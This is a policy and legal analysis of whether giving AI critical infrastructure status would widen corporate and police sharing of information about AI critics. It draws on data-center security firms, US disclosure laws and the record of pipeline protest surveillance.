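Kroll, a much larger firm, markets to data center operators. In a June article on its website, it advertised "risk intelligence" on subjects including "public controversy, labor tensions, executive visibility, activism, geopolitical pressure." That list is broad enough to cover the security guards at OpenAI and Anthropic, who authorized a strike over pay around the start of September. Boguslaw does not name any operator that has bought the service.

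Liferaft, which belongs to the security company Securitas, monitored several months of posts on social media and online forums for a report on "Threats to AI Infrastructure and Executives," published on 31 July. Liferaft analyzed thousands of posts that referred to anger at AI executives, opposition to new data centers, or grievances about the resources that data centers use.

These are mostly counts of opinions. Boguslaw doesn't say how many posts threatened anyone, and the number of people posting may be smaller than the number of posts, because one angry person can write hundreds. Liferaft also warned of a shift "from personal frustration to coordinated rhetoric," which it said matches how movements organize. Lawful movements also organize this way, including the residents who put data centers on local ballots in November.

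Boguslaw's article opens with the claim that such firms are "selling dossiers about critics." A dossier is normally a file on a particular person or group, but the materials Boguslaw quotes are about trends in public opinion, and none names an individual opponent of AI. They show that the firms see a market for this work and describe ordinary dissent in the language of security threats. They are not evidence that a client can buy a file on a local activist, although a firm that already collects social media posts could probably produce one.

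These firms earn more when clients feel threatened, which is a reason to treat their warnings with some caution. The Information's *Silicon Valley Embraces New Breed of Bodyguards After Altman Attack, AI Backlash* reported that business boomed for security firms after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

### Will companies report too much?

The case for monitoring is strong when it concerns violence. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had a manifesto that warned of humanity's "extinction" by AI, according to Fortune (2026). Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone, The Wall Street Journal reported. The encounter ended without violence. His words could have been a threat, a sincere warning or a delusion,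 and a security team would want to know whether he had contacted the company before.

A company can also do great harm by staying silent. In 2025, OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user, but its leaders decided the case did not involve a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and did nothing more. Eight months later, in February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five children at a school, according to Mother Jones (2026). Local police already knew of the killer's other worrying behavior, so a report might not have prevented the attack, but it could have given them another reason to act.

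Such cases push companies to report more. A California woman has sued OpenAI, saying it knew her stalker was dangerous but failed to warn the people named in his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Florida's attorney general also announced a subpoena to OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a mass shooting at Florida State University.

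Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the *Standard* that companies face "significant liability" if they fail to report a crime that then happens. He had some sympathy for Anthropic, but warned that as AI companies "become more hated, there's more pressure on them to over-disclose," as Common Dreams reported. He added that companies would do this knowing that the police shouldn't be targeting some of the people being reported.

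Goldman's warning seems right because a company that fails to report a killer may face lawsuits and public anger, but if it reports someone who was joking, that person deals with the police and the company usually loses one customer at most. A company that people hate will probably also receive more angry messages, so more of its mistakes will affect its critics. The risk is greatest when the alleged target is the company itself, as in San Francisco, because the people deciding whether to call the police may be frightened for themselves or their colleagues.

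This is an argument about incentives, and the known cases don't show how often companies report harmless people. Liability gives a company a reason to report an ambiguous threat, but little reason to tell the police about a peaceful march or a complaint about electricity bills. A company that did so would need some other motive, such as wanting the police present or wanting to weaken its opponents.

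## What information about people could be exchanged, and what would the designation add?

A designation would add little to what AI companies can legally tell the government about people, because almost every channel is already open to them. Boguslaw says it would "expand the ability" of companies and federal law enforcement to exchange information on US citizens. This is therefore weak as a legal claim but more plausible as a prediction about behavior, because officials who meet an industry regularly will probably hear more about its opponents.

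Six channels matter most:

| Channel | What it carries | Can AI companies use it now? |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 information-sharing act | Technical data about hacking, between companies and the government or among companies | Yes |
| Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | Nonpublic information about threats and weak points, from companies to DHS | Probably, for their most important facilities |
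| ISACs | Warnings among companies in one industry, and between them and agencies | Yes, by forming or joining one |
| InfraGard | Warnings between the FBI and vetted people who work in infrastructure | Probably, as part of information technology |
| Suspicious activity reports | Accounts of possibly criminal behavior, from anyone to the police | Yes |
| Emergency disclosure | Users' messages, from a service provider to the government when someone is in danger | Yes |

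### The 2015 information-sharing act

The 2015 act protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators," whether or not their industry is on the list of sectors. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows any "non-Federal entity" to exchange indicators with the government or with another such entity for a cybersecurity purpose. The U.S. Code defines that term to include any person, company or nonprofit, so OpenAI can already use the act.

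An indicator is information needed to describe or identify things like a security flaw, a way around a security control, or the harm done by an attack, according to the definitions reprinted on congress.wiki. A "cybersecurity threat" must be an action on or through an information system and must be "not protected by the First Amendment." A peaceful march or a speech at a council meeting meets neither requirement.

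Indicators can still identify people. An email address that sent malicious links is useful to other companies, but it may belong to a real person. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to a threat. But a company that hasn't looked closely may not know that the information is unrelated. It can also leave in the name of a suspected hacker.

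People who test AI models for flaws are probably the critics with the most reason to worry about this channel. A researcher who publishes a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might, on a broad reading, have described a way around a security control. The act offers some protection, because breaking a consumer term of service is not enough by itself to count as a cybersecurity threat.

When a company sends an indicator through DHS's automated system, it also goes to the Justice Department (which includes the FBI), the Defense, Energy, Commerce and Treasury departments, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The U.S. Code allows federal agencies to use indicators only for cybersecurity, dealing with specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, protecting children, and investigating certain crimes such as identity theft and espionage. State and local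 police can use them for the same purposes.

"Serious economic harm" is the vaguest item on the list. A company might say that a blockade of its building site threatened such harm, but the act would not protect the company for sending a report about the blockade, because the report would not be a cyber threat indicator.

The act also preserves all "otherwise lawful disclosures," including reports of suspected crimes, according to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*. A company can therefore report a person to the police without following the act's rules on personal information, but the act wouldn't then protect it from lawsuits. The government can't use the act to make a company provide information, and it can't refuse to share indicators with a company because the company sent none.

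Agencies can also share information with companies. Federal officials must have procedures for sharing indicators, including sharing classified ones with company staff who have security clearances. Agencies must also remove unrelated personal details and have a procedure for notifying Americans whose information they shared in violation of the act.

A designation could also make incident reporting mandatory under CIRCIA. *Title 6, §681e* limits what federal agencies can do with those reports, in terms that closely follow the 2015 act.

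#### Is the act still in force?

The federal cyber information-sharing act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. It originally ran until 30 September 2025 and has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the liability protections through 2035.

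Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, says a long-term renewal of the act must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the act lapsed again, companies would lose its protections for new sharing, so their lawyers might advise them to share less, though the lapse would not make sharing illegal. A designation would not restore those protections.

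### The 2002 act

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 exempts sensitive security information that a company gives DHS from public release under the Freedom of Information Act. Nobody can use the information directly in a civil lawsuit against the company without the company's consent. Officials can use it to protect infrastructure and to investigate or prosecute crimes, and they can share it with state and local governments for the same purposes.

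This channel suits information about critics better than the 2015 act does, because it covers physical threats. The definition on congress.wiki includes "actual, potential, or threatened interference" with critical infrastructure through a physical or computer-based attack "or other similar conduct." The conduct must break the law, harm interstate commerce, or threaten public health or safety. Any one of these is enough, so a company could argue that some lawful conduct counts. But a boycott is not much like an attack, and people chaining themselves to a substation gate would be a closer case.

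The 2002 act also lacks the 2015 act's duty to remove personal information. A company could name the people it suspected, and those people would have trouble finding out. But the information must not be "customarily in the public domain," which rules out a public speech or an advertised march.

A designation might make a small legal difference here. The 2002 act depends on the statutory definition of critical infrastructure, not on the list of sectors, so DHS could already accept a submission about a very important data center. If AI were a sector, a lab could more easily argue that its facilities qualified. The lab could already tell DHS the same things without the act's protections, but the designation would make such reports safer for the company and harder for the public to see.

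### ISACs and InfraGard

An AI ISAC could circulate information about people without a designation. The law defines an information sharing organization to include any "formal or informal" group that companies or public bodies create to analyze and share infrastructure security information. That information can be about physical threats as well as hacking.

The Space ISAC gives some idea of what a group can do without its own sector. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Visner (2026) described a watch center in Colorado Springs that monitors threats using data from members, partners and open sources. The ISAC has agreements with several US agencies and with governments abroad. It labels its reports with DHS's Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how widely recipients can share them. An AI ISAC could use the same labels, but it would need a separate rule on whether a report should name a protester.

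InfraGard is an FBI program that began in Cleveland in 1996. Its members are individuals, not companies, and the FBI checks their backgrounds before admitting them. They can read bulletins that the FBI doesn't publish and meet its agents at local events. The program is organized around infrastructure sectors, and an AI lab's security manager could probably join under information technology. Giving AI its own sector might attract more members from the labs and lead to more bulletins written for them.

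InfraGard membership matters mainly because it makes informal contact easy. It gives nobody a special right to see FBI files. In 2004 the American Civil Liberties Union warned that InfraGard might turn companies into the FBI's eyes and ears. That worry is reasonable for AI companies in particular, because a chatbot company can see far more of what its customers think than an electricity company can.

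### Suspicious activity reports

Anyone can report suspicious behavior to the police, and doing so has never required a designation. For example, a guard at a data center might report someone photographing the backup generators. Police or fusion center analysts then decide whether the report meets a national standard. If it does, they can share it with other fusion centers and the FBI.

The standard covers behavior "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or other crime. Under it, analysts should not share reports of First Amendment activity unless specific facts point to a crime. But ordinary acts such as taking photographs or asking questions can qualify if they seem suspicious enough, and people disagree about what is suspicious.

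James Prigoff, a photographer in his eighties, was among five men who sued over the program. He had tried to photograph a famous painted gas tank in Boston, and an FBI agent later looked for him at his home in California. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government in *Gill v. Department of Justice* in 2019, allowing it to keep a standard lower than the "reasonable suspicion" that federal rules require for other shared intelligence files.

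A designation could affect what analysts look for. The standard has a category for incidents of special concern to a particular sector. If AI became a sector, officials might write guidance on what suspicious behavior looks like around a data center or a lab. Good guidance could reduce the number of useless reports, but guidance that listed "hostility to AI" as suspicious would increase it.

### Why are chatbot conversations different?

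A chatbot company holds a record of things people might never say in public. Its systems may also scan the conversations, and its model writes one side of each. When someone threatens the company, it is both the possible victim and the holder of the evidence.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer communications or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. Under one exception in Section 2702 of Title 18, a provider can give messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Disclosure under this exception is voluntary and doesn't require a warrant.

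Other exceptions apply when the user consents or when disclosure is necessary to protect the provider's rights or property. Users' names and other account records have less protection than their messages. A provider can give these records to another private company even when there is no emergency, though its privacy policy or other laws might forbid it. None of these rules mentions a critical infrastructure designation.

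If the 1986 act covers chatbots, a summary of a conversation counts as its contents, because the act defines "contents" to include a message's "substance, purport, or meaning." Anthropic would then have needed a legal exception even for the summary it gave the police in the San Francisco case.

How far the act covers chatbots is uncertain. Congress wrote it with email and rented computing in mind. A chatbot processes customers' data on a remote computer, which sounds like a service the act covers. But the act protects data held by such a service only if the provider holds it solely to provide storage or processing and isn't authorized to access it for other purposes. A company that trains models on conversations might not meet those conditions. It could also argue that it is the intended recipient of the user's messages, and a recipient can usually agree to disclose them.

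If the act doesn't apply, the main limits on voluntary disclosure would be the company's own promises, state privacy laws and consumer protection law. Users would then have much less protection than most of them probably expect.

Constitutional protection for chatbot conversations is also uncertain. The Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* in 2010 that the government needs a warrant to force a provider to hand over the contents of email. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States*. Users can argue that conversations with a chatbot are at least as private. But in February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed disclosure to the authorities. Whether police need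 a warrant is a separate question, but prosecutors could use the same reasoning.

These cases are mainly about what the government can demand. The Fourth Amendment does not normally stop a private company from searching its own records and volunteering what it finds. The 2015 act lets companies monitor their own systems for cybersecurity purposes even where another law would forbid it, so a lab can scan conversations for hacking attempts. That permission does not cover looking for people planning a protest.

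### What limits the government's files?

#### The Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute expressly authorizes the record, the person agrees, or the record is "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity." The rule does not apply to companies or local police.

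The law enforcement exception matters most, and courts disagree about how long it lasts. In *Garris v. FBI* in 2019, the Ninth Circuit ordered the FBI to delete a 2004 memo on the people who ran the website Antiwar.com, because the memo was no longer pertinent to any authorized activity. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, had ruled in 1996 that a record must be pertinent only when the agency collects it.

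The *Garris* court let the FBI keep a second memo about planned protests at a shareholders' meeting of Halliburton, an oil services company. The FBI had helped local police prepare for the meeting, and the court thought the record was still relevant to security. The ruling is worrying for people who protest against AI companies, because the FBI might be able to justify keeping a record of a peaceful march whenever the bureau helps with security.

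The Privacy Act also restricts what agencies can tell companies about a person. But agencies can publish notices listing "routine uses" that allow disclosure without the person's consent, and these can include warning a possible target. If a notice allows disclosure to owners of critical infrastructure, a designation would make it easier for an official to justify sharing information with an AI lab.

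#### Shared police intelligence files

A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, covers intelligence databases that police agencies share and run with certain federal funds. Police can add a person only if they have reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime. They cannot record political views or associations unless these relate directly to the suspected crime. They must also review each record within five years and delete it if it is no longer valid.

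These are good rules, but they don't cover a lot of the information agencies handle. Agencies generally treat tips and suspicious activity reports as outside the regulation until an investigation produces reasonable suspicion. A threat bulletin sent by email may also never enter a covered database. This helps explain how fusion centers could collect criticism of data centers without first suspecting the critics of a crime.

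#### The FBI's guidelines

The attorney general's 2008 guidelines let FBI agents open an "assessment" without factual evidence that someone has committed a crime. They need an authorized purpose, such as preventing terrorism, and cannot investigate people solely because of their speech. During an assessment, agents can search public records, interview people, use informants and watch someone in public.

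The word "solely" restricts agents less than it appears to. An agent who wanted to look into an AI critic could cite the critic's speech and one other fact, such as a trip to a city where someone vandalized a data center. A supervisor might reject such a weak reason, but the critic could not easily challenge a decision they never heard about. The guidelines are also internal rules, which an attorney general can change without a vote in Congress.

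### What could change without a new law?

A designation could increase the flow of information even if none of these rules changed. The Congressional Research Service describes the "critical infrastructure community" as "more concept than organization," made up of businesses, researchers, officials, law enforcement and others who work on security. Joining it would mean more briefings and contacts. A lab's security manager who knows an FBI agent personally will probably report an ambiguous incident sooner than one who has to call a public tip line.

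More lab employees might also receive security clearances, which would let agencies show them classified warnings. Agencies might put more analysts on threats to AI, especially if the president ordered the intelligence estimates that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants. Most of this work would presumably be about foreign hackers. But an analyst who writes regularly about threats to data centers will also need domestic material, and opposition to data centers is much easier to find than foreign plots.

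These effects are hard to prove in advance, and an ANCHOR-CI council or the planned AI ISAC could produce some of them without the designation. Congress could also change the incentives without creating a new sector. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about certain AI security risks in good faith, which would remove one legal worry about sharing with competitors.

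Closer contact could also create a legal problem for the government. If investigators asked a lab to search its users' conversations for a particular person or plan, a court might treat the lab as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment would apply. A court is much less likely to do so if the lab voluntarily reports what it has already found. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which happened, because a suggestion made in a private meeting leaves little evidence.

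### The civil liberties objection

Civil liberties groups worry more about what agencies already do with the information they receive than about the designation itself. Restore the Fourth's *AI Makes Surveillance Simple* (2026) argues that AI and recent legal changes make it easier for FBI agents to spy on Americans who are not involved in any crime. The group, which campaigns against mass surveillance, credits research by Pat Eddington of the libertarian Cato Institute. It also says that bodies that could have caught abuses have become politicized, lost power or closed.

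If this is right, rules that depend on officials policing themselves deserve less trust than before. The 2015 act, for example, relies heavily on the attorney general and homeland security secretary to write and review its privacy guidelines. It also exempts indicators from public records requests, so journalists can't easily check whether companies are removing personal details. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the act before it passed because of its vague definitions and broad immunity for companies.

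Supporters can reply that the act confines sharing to threats, which is a good answer for cyber threat indicators. The definition of an indicator excludes First Amendment activity, so a company that sent DHS a list of marchers could not honestly claim to be sharing an indicator. According to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, business groups are now pressing for a 10-year renewal of the act, which is a law about hacking.

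The reply is weaker for the other channels. The 2002 act covers a broader range of threats, suspicious activity reports depend on judgment, and no statutory definition applies to an informal conversation between a guard and a police officer. A designation that came with a written ban on sharing information about lawful protest would answer much of the objection. The ban would be a small burden on companies, since they could still report violence, trespass and hacking.

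### Three invented cases

#### A resident at a council meeting

A retired teacher tells her town council that a proposed data center will raise her electricity bill. She says her neighbors will fight it "every step of the way."

Today, neither the 2015 act nor the 2002 act would cover a report about her. She has done nothing to a computer system, and she spoke in public about a planning decision. She has sent no chatbot messages for a company to disclose. An analyst following the standard for suspicious activity reports would reject a report about her speech, and the FBI would normally have no lawful reason to keep a record of it.

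But the developer's security staff could write down her name and mention her to the police or other companies. The federal rules described above would not stop a company from repeating her public remarks. A fusion center could also put her complaint in a bulletin about threats to data centers.

A designation would not change the legal answer, but it might lead an official to ask developers at a sector meeting about local opposition, or to mention the town in a report on risks to AI. Her name would be unnecessary in that report, though a careless author might include it.

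#### An organizer of a march

An organizer advertises a march of 500 people to a lab's office. In a private group chat, a few of the marchers discuss sitting down in the lobby and refusing to leave.

The lab can already send the advertisement to the police, who have ordinary reasons to plan for a large crowd. If someone leaks the chat to the lab, the lab can report the planned trespass too. It would have a weak case for protection under the 2002 act, because a sit-in isn't much like a physical attack and an office may not count as critical infrastructure. If FBI agents helped prepare for the march, the Halliburton ruling suggests they might be able to keep a record of it.

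A designation would probably matter most in this case. The lab might have regular contacts at CISA and the FBI, who could ask about upcoming protests before a major product launch. An AI ISAC might tell other labs that the same organizer was planning marches at their offices. A file that would once have stayed with the city's police could reach several agencies and companies, although the law already allowed all of them to receive the same information.

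#### A user who types a threat

A user tells a chatbot, "I'm going to burn down your data center on Saturday night, when nobody's there."

The company can probably disclose this today. A fire could kill a guard or a firefighter, so the company could reasonably believe that someone was in danger. If it owned the data center, it could also rely on the exception for protecting its property. The 2015 act would be a poor fit, because the user is threatening arson rather than hacking. If the user had asked for help breaking into the building's cooling controls, the company could share the technical details of the attempt with DHS and other labs.

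After a designation, the same exceptions would apply, but the report might move faster. The company might call an FBI agent it already knew, and the FBI might treat a threat to a critical sector as more urgent. Agents might also tell the company whether the user had threatened other data centers. That could help stop a real arsonist, but agents might also visit a user who was joking before anyone at the company had read the rest of the conversation.

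## What happened to protesters when pipelines were protected as critical infrastructure?

Companies, local police and federal agents shared information about people who opposed oil and gas pipelines, including people who had broken no law. Pipelines belong to two sectors designated as critical infrastructure, energy and transportation systems, so this history gives some support to Boguslaw's prediction about AI. But company money, willing sheriffs and counterterrorism programs explain the surveillance better than the designation does.

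### Standing Rock

The Dakota Access Pipeline is 1,172 miles long and runs near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota. From April 2016, Indigenous activists and their allies spent months trying to block its construction. Over Labor Day weekend, security guards attacked protesters with dogs. Energy Transfer Partners, the company building the pipeline, then put TigerSwan in charge of security. A former commander in the Army's Delta Force had founded TigerSwan during the Iraq War, and the firm began as a contractor for the US military and State Department.

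TigerSwan treated the protesters much like insurgents. The Intercept's *Leaked Documents Reveal Counterterrorism Tactics Used at Standing Rock* (2017) drew on more than 100 internal documents from a TigerSwan contractor and over 1,000 from public records requests. TigerSwan's staff compared the movement to jihadist fighters and named dozens of opponents, some with little public connection to the protests. They kept photographs, license plate numbers and a list of "persons of interest." Agents using false names won protesters' trust and reported back.

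Much of this information reached the police. TigerSwan emailed briefings to sheriffs, and by mid-September it had a liaison inside the police command center. Officials in Bismarck could watch live video of protesters filmed from the pipeline company's helicopter. In March 2017, TigerSwan discussed "persons of interest" at a meeting with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and a Joint Terrorism Task Force, a team of federal agents and local police.

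A sheriff's deputy emailed "company intel" about a woman to other officers, including two FBI agents. The deputy called her a "strong Shia Islamic" and noted that she had made several trips overseas. Neither her religion nor her travel was evidence of a crime. Security staff also tracked Gary Tomlin, a 63-year-old freelance reporter who was driving the length of the pipeline to write about it. An analyst thought he was hiding his true intentions.

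Boguslaw's claim is about an exchange of information, but the published examples mostly show TigerSwan giving information to the police. TigerSwan did report that one sheriff had agreed to share information, and it planned to coordinate its files on individuals with police intelligence staff.

The sheriffs used their ordinary power to police protests, some of which involved trespassing, and did not need a special law. The Morton County sheriff's department said it stayed in touch with TigerSwan to learn where construction was happening and respond to illegal activity.

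TigerSwan didn't have a license to provide security in North Dakota. It told the state's licensing board that it was doing "management and IT consulting," but in November 2016 it sent an operative to infiltrate a camp, according to The Intercept (2020). The operative's briefing slides listed "independent press" among the "belligerents." The board denied TigerSwan's license application that December and sued the company, which agreed in 2020 to pay $175,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The suit was about the license, so it didn't settle whether TigerSwan could lawfully share what it had collected.

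Energy Transfer also lost a court case to keep TigerSwan's files secret, according to The Intercept's *After Spying on Standing Rock, TigerSwan Shopped Anti-Protest "Counterinsurgency"* (2023). The files show that TigerSwan tried to sell its methods to other oil companies. It had also provided police with helicopter flights, medics and security guards, and worked with the National Sheriffs' Association to influence news coverage (The Intercept, 2023).

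### Jordan Cove

Jordan Cove was a proposed $10 billion gas export terminal on the Oregon coast, with a pipeline about 230 miles long. Pembina, the Canadian company behind it, paid at least $2 million between 2016 and 2020 for a unit in the Coos County Sheriff's Office. The unit monitored the project's opponents and worked with private security, according to The Intercept (2020). Pembina also paid $26,250 for a two-day course at a casino. Police and corporate security staff learned there how to use propaganda against protesters, according to Type Investigations' *A Canadian Energy Company Bought an Oregon Sheriff's Unit* (2020).

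Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, confirmed that the sheriff's office shared information about pipeline opponents through a regional task force. The task force's email list included people at the FBI, the Justice Department and the Bureau of Land Management, according to the Cato Institute. It also included a public relations company that supported the pipeline, according to the East Oregonian's *Judge restricts scope of suit challenging Oregon’s anti-terrorism fusion center* (2022). This is better evidence that police gave information to a company's side than anything at Standing Rock. A public relations firm has no role in policing and no obvious need for police emails about activists.

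Analysts at Oregon's fusion center, known as TITAN, also monitored a film screening and a hike along the proposed route, according to the Policing Project's *Fossil fuel pipeline protestors ask Oregon court to reinstate lawsuit* (2025). The Policing Project, based at New York University's law school, represents four of the opponents, so this is one side's account. But the Oregon Department of Justice, which runs the center, also found a problem in an internal investigation. It told a fusion center employee that it planned to dismiss him, and he resigned.

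Oregon law bars police from collecting information about people's political, religious or social views unless it directly relates to a criminal investigation and they have reasonable grounds to suspect the person or group. The law was already in force during the monitoring at Jordan Cove but didn't prevent it. Critics of AI might want a similar rule, but the Jordan Cove case suggests that someone outside the police needs to enforce it.

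The four opponents sued in December 2021, arguing that no state law had authorized the fusion center. The trial judge accepted that they had suffered "actual injury" and could sue, but dismissed the case in March 2025. According to *Farrell-Smith v. Oregon Department of Justice* (Berry, Greenberg and Brandt, 2025), the judge inferred that the center was lawful because the legislature had funded it and the governor had long known about it. That seems a weak basis for an intelligence program, since lawmakers can approve a budget without knowing what analysts will do with the money.

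The plaintiffs appealed. The Policing Project's *oregon titan lawsuit* page lists a Court of Appeals document dated 21 October 2026, apparently the decision, but does not describe the outcome. The center was still operating in April, when the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon TITAN Fusion Center Earns National Recognition for Intelligence Excellence* (2026) announced awards for its staff, partly for their work protecting critical infrastructure.

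The monitoring did not save the pipeline. Its developers told federal regulators in December 2021 that they would not go ahead.

### Line 3

Enbridge, another Canadian company, built its Line 3 oil pipeline across northern Minnesota in 2020 and 2021. Police arrested or cited about 1,000 people during the protests. The state's Public Utilities Commission had required Enbridge to fund an account that reimbursed police and other agencies, so that local taxpayers would not have to pay. The account paid out more than $8 million, including for wages, training, equipment and monitoring demonstrators.

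A state-appointed manager approved the claims, which made the arrangement more independent than Pembina's funding of a sheriff's unit. But it still gave police a reason to do more, because sheriffs could recover the cost of sending deputies to watch protesters. There is better public evidence about this money than about what Enbridge and the police told each other about individuals.

Protesters won some court cases. In 2022, a Minnesota judge ruled that Hubbard County could not block the driveway to a protest camp on private land. In 2023, another judge dismissed charges against three Anishinaabe women who had protested along the route. Neither ruling struck down the reimbursement account.

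### State laws against protest at critical infrastructure

About 20 states have passed laws since 2017 that increase the penalties for trespassing on or damaging critical infrastructure. Counts vary because some of these laws cover only damage or only certain facilities. Oklahoma passed one of the first. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of companies and mostly conservative state lawmakers, then based a model bill on Oklahoma's law.

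In Oklahoma, a person who enters a critical infrastructure facility intending to damage it commits a felony, even if they cause no damage. An organization that conspires with the offender can owe ten times the offender's fine. A fine that large could bankrupt a small campaign group, so the law may discourage groups from helping with any protest that might involve trespassing.

Each legislature writes its own definition of critical infrastructure, so these laws don't depend on the federal list of sectors. Oklahoma's definition includes refineries, power plants, substations, dams and telephone switching offices. Louisiana extended its law in 2018 to pipelines and to sites where critical infrastructure is under construction. Anyone who enters without permission can go to prison for up to five years.

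Neither the Oklahoma law nor the Louisiana law named data centers when it passed, though a data center's own substation or power plant might be covered. States have often amended their lists of critical infrastructure, and they can add data centers whether or not the president designates AI as critical infrastructure, so protesters would have to check their state's current law to know what it covers. A federal designation wouldn't change the state lists automatically, but it would give lawmakers a good argument for adding data centers.

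Challenges to these laws have had mixed results. Louisiana police used the 2018 law to arrest opponents of the Bayou Bridge oil pipeline, and in 2021 a prosecutor dropped the cases against 16 people. A constitutional challenge to the law failed in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in 2025. In South Dakota, a federal judge blocked parts of a 2019 law on "riot boosting," under which people could owe damages for encouraging a riot they had not joined. The state then agreed not to enforce those parts. The South Dakota law was easier to challenge because it targeted speech, while most critical infrastructure laws target trespass and damage.

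### What does the Constitution allow?

The First Amendment protects a lot of angry speech, including some that advocates breaking the law. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of taking revenge on the government. The government can punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to cause "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed.

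The Philadelphia blog post that urged readers to "smash the screens" named no target and no time, so the First Amendment probably protects it. It probably wouldn't protect a person who told a crowd with hammers to break into the data center in front of them. Threats against particular people fall under a different rule and can be crimes even if no attack is imminent.

*Brandenburg* limits what the government can punish, but it does not stop an analyst from reading a post and putting it in a bulletin. *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) makes that practice harder to challenge in court. In that case, activists sued over the Army's collection of information on civilians' political activities, which they said discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against them, saying that a "subjective chill" was not enough and that they needed to show a specific harm or the threat of one.

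This makes it hard for people to sue in federal court if the government has only watched them. They may not know that a file exists, and if they do, they still need to show what harm it caused. An arrest, a lost job or discrimination would make their case much stronger. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Muslims sue New York City because they said the police had singled them out by religion.

State courts can be more generous than federal courts because they set their own rules on who can sue. The Oregon judge accepted that the monitoring had made the plaintiffs anxious about lawful protest and that this counted as an injury. The plaintiffs got further than the activists in *Laird*, but they still lost in the trial court.

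### Did the designation cause the surveillance?

The Dakota Access Pipeline had the same federal status in every Iowa county it crossed, but sheriffs behaved differently. In October 2016, TigerSwan praised higher bail in Lee County because it might deter protesters from risking arrest, and complained that police in Calhoun, Boone and Webster counties were reluctant to arrest or cite trespassers. These complaints were about arrests rather than surveillance, but they show how much depended on local police.

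Federal counterterrorism work also led to surveillance of pipeline opponents. In 2013 the FBI opened a file on opponents of Keystone XL, a proposed oil pipeline from Canada, and agents monitored activists without approvals that the attorney general's rules required, according to Common Dreams (2015). Federman (2019) reported that the FBI had identified more than a dozen opponents of fossil fuel projects in investigations related to domestic terrorism. An intelligence division of the State Department also collected hundreds of pages on Keystone activists, according to Type Investigations' *How the US Government Began Its Decade-Long Campaign Against the Anti-Pipeline Movement* (2024). The department had authority over the pipeline because it would cross the Canadian border, not because of the critical infrastructure designation.

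The FBI appears to have opened its Keystone file after meeting TransCanada, the company behind the pipeline. This detail supports Boguslaw's argument, because a critical infrastructure designation would probably lead to more meetings between AI companies and federal agents, and the Keystone case suggests that investigations can follow such meetings. But the FBI can meet any company with or without a designation, and the TransCanada meeting did not necessarily cause the investigation.

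Police have also watched people who had no connection to infrastructure. Oregon's fusion center prepared reports on the Women's March and tracked the locations of people who used the Black Lives Matter hashtag, according to the Policing Project. One of the center's threat assessments was about the Oregon Department of Justice's own director of civil rights.

Some designated industries have faced determined opponents without any known surveillance on this scale. Dams are a designated sector, and tribes and environmentalists campaigned for about two decades to remove four of them on the Klamath River, in the same region as Jordan Cove. Crews finished removing them in 2024. No reports appear to have surfaced of the dams' owner, PacifiCorp, paying for comparable police monitoring of the campaign, though reporters may not have looked as hard for it. PacifiCorp also agreed to give up the dams,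 so it had less reason to treat its opponents as a threat.

Pipelines were already critical infrastructure when these protests began, so we can't use them to see what changes when an industry first gets that status. We can make that comparison with election systems, which became critical infrastructure in January 2017. CISA then took on work to protect them and came to see false claims about voting as part of that job. In 2020, its staff forwarded state and local election officials' complaints about posts to social media companies.

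Supporters saw this as a way to stop people from spreading wrong voting dates, while opponents called it censorship. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs challenging this and other government contacts with the platforms lacked standing. The comparison has limits because CISA was not compiling files on activists, but it shows that a designation can lead officials to pay attention to what people say about a sector as well as to attacks on it. It supports Boguslaw's prediction more strongly than the pipeline cases do, since the pipelines' status never changed.

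### How are AI companies different?

Like pipelines, data centers are large construction projects that can anger the people who live nearby, and they have wealthy owners who may want help from a local sheriff. A developer that paid for deputies to monitor opponents, as Pembina did, could cause many of the same problems long before the president made any decision about AI.

Companies that run chatbots differ more from pipeline companies, because they may already have records of their critics' conversations. TigerSwan had to send agents into camps to learn what protesters were planning. If protesters used a chatbot to plan a march, the company that runs it might have a written record of the plan. At Standing Rock, about seven people monitored social media for the police. A chatbot company could search its own records much faster.

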